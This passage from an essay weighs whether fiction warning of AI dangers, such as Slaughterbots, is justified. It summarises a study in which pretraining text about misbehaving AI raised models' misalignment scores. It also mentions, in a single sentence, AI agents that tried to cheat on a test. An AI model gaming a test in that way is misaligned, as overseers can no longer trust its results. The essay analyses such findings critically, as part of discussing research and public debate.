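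*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by pretraining models on different amounts of text about AI that behaves well or badly. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of general text before developers shape it into something like a helpful assistant in post-training. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's output.

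Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI to the training data notably increased misaligned behaviour. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut misalignment scores from 45 to 9 percent. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

The researchers chose the training text themselves, so this is stronger evidence of cause and effect than a survey of people who chose which films to watch. But they studied discussion of AI in general, so the result doesn't show that novels or film scripts have the same effect. They also increased the share of such documents. A single new film would barely change that share, although a large genre might matter. The models were small by current standards, and a score on a misalignment test doesn't measure how often a model would cause harm in use.

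The objection applies to newspaper articles, safety research and reports of real incidents as well as to fiction. Anyone who accepted it as a reason for silence would have to stop publishing investigations like the one into the Hugging Face attack, which would be a serious loss. The agents' attempt to cheat on a test also doesn't resemble the usual film plot, so stories are unlikely to fully explain misbehaviour.

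Developers also have a remedy that doesn't require campaigners to keep quiet, because they choose the training text. Tice and colleagues recommend that developers consider alignment as well as capabilities during pretraining. The documents about well-behaved AI don't need a plot, since nobody has to enjoy reading them. But campaigners can't make developers use this remedy, and a campaigner who thinks they won't has a small extra reason to prefer a dull report with few copies to a popular story that people discuss online for years.

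### When a warning story is defensible

These objections concern people who use fiction to change the public's mind about a real danger. A studio that only wants to entertain has no duty to give a forecast. A campaign story can still be justified if its makers meet several conditions.

Makers of advocacy fiction should be able to state the danger as an argument without the characters, and they should publish that argument where viewers will find it. Russell's point about numbers meets this condition because a reader who has never seen *Slaughterbots* can follow it and look for a flaw. The terrorists' easy success in the film does not meet this condition. If the argument turns out to be wrong, the makers should withdraw the story, even if it is successful.

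Advocates who use fiction should also say which parts they invented or exaggerated for drama. Russell did some of this when he described the executive's boast as what a salesman would say, but he did so in an interview that most viewers presumably never read. The makers of *The Day After* released a list of the writer's sources, and a critic could then see that most of the sources favoured disarmament or stressed how destructive a war would be.

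Any remedy needs its own argument, or viewers will come up with their own remedy, as Reagan did. Campaigners should also be willing to let their opponents use the same methods. If someone would call a film manipulative for showing a country left defenceless by a ban on AI weapons, they can't consistently defend *Slaughterbots* just because its makers meant well.

Probability is the hardest thing to fit into a story, as Yudkowsky's parody of the titanium sword shows, but it can be given outside the story. Russell told Crowder that engineers could probably produce such drones in less than two years with an effort like the Manhattan Project. That is a claim about what is possible, and viewers also needed to know how likely he thought it was that anyone would do it. A closing caption could have given his estimate and named an expert who disagreed.
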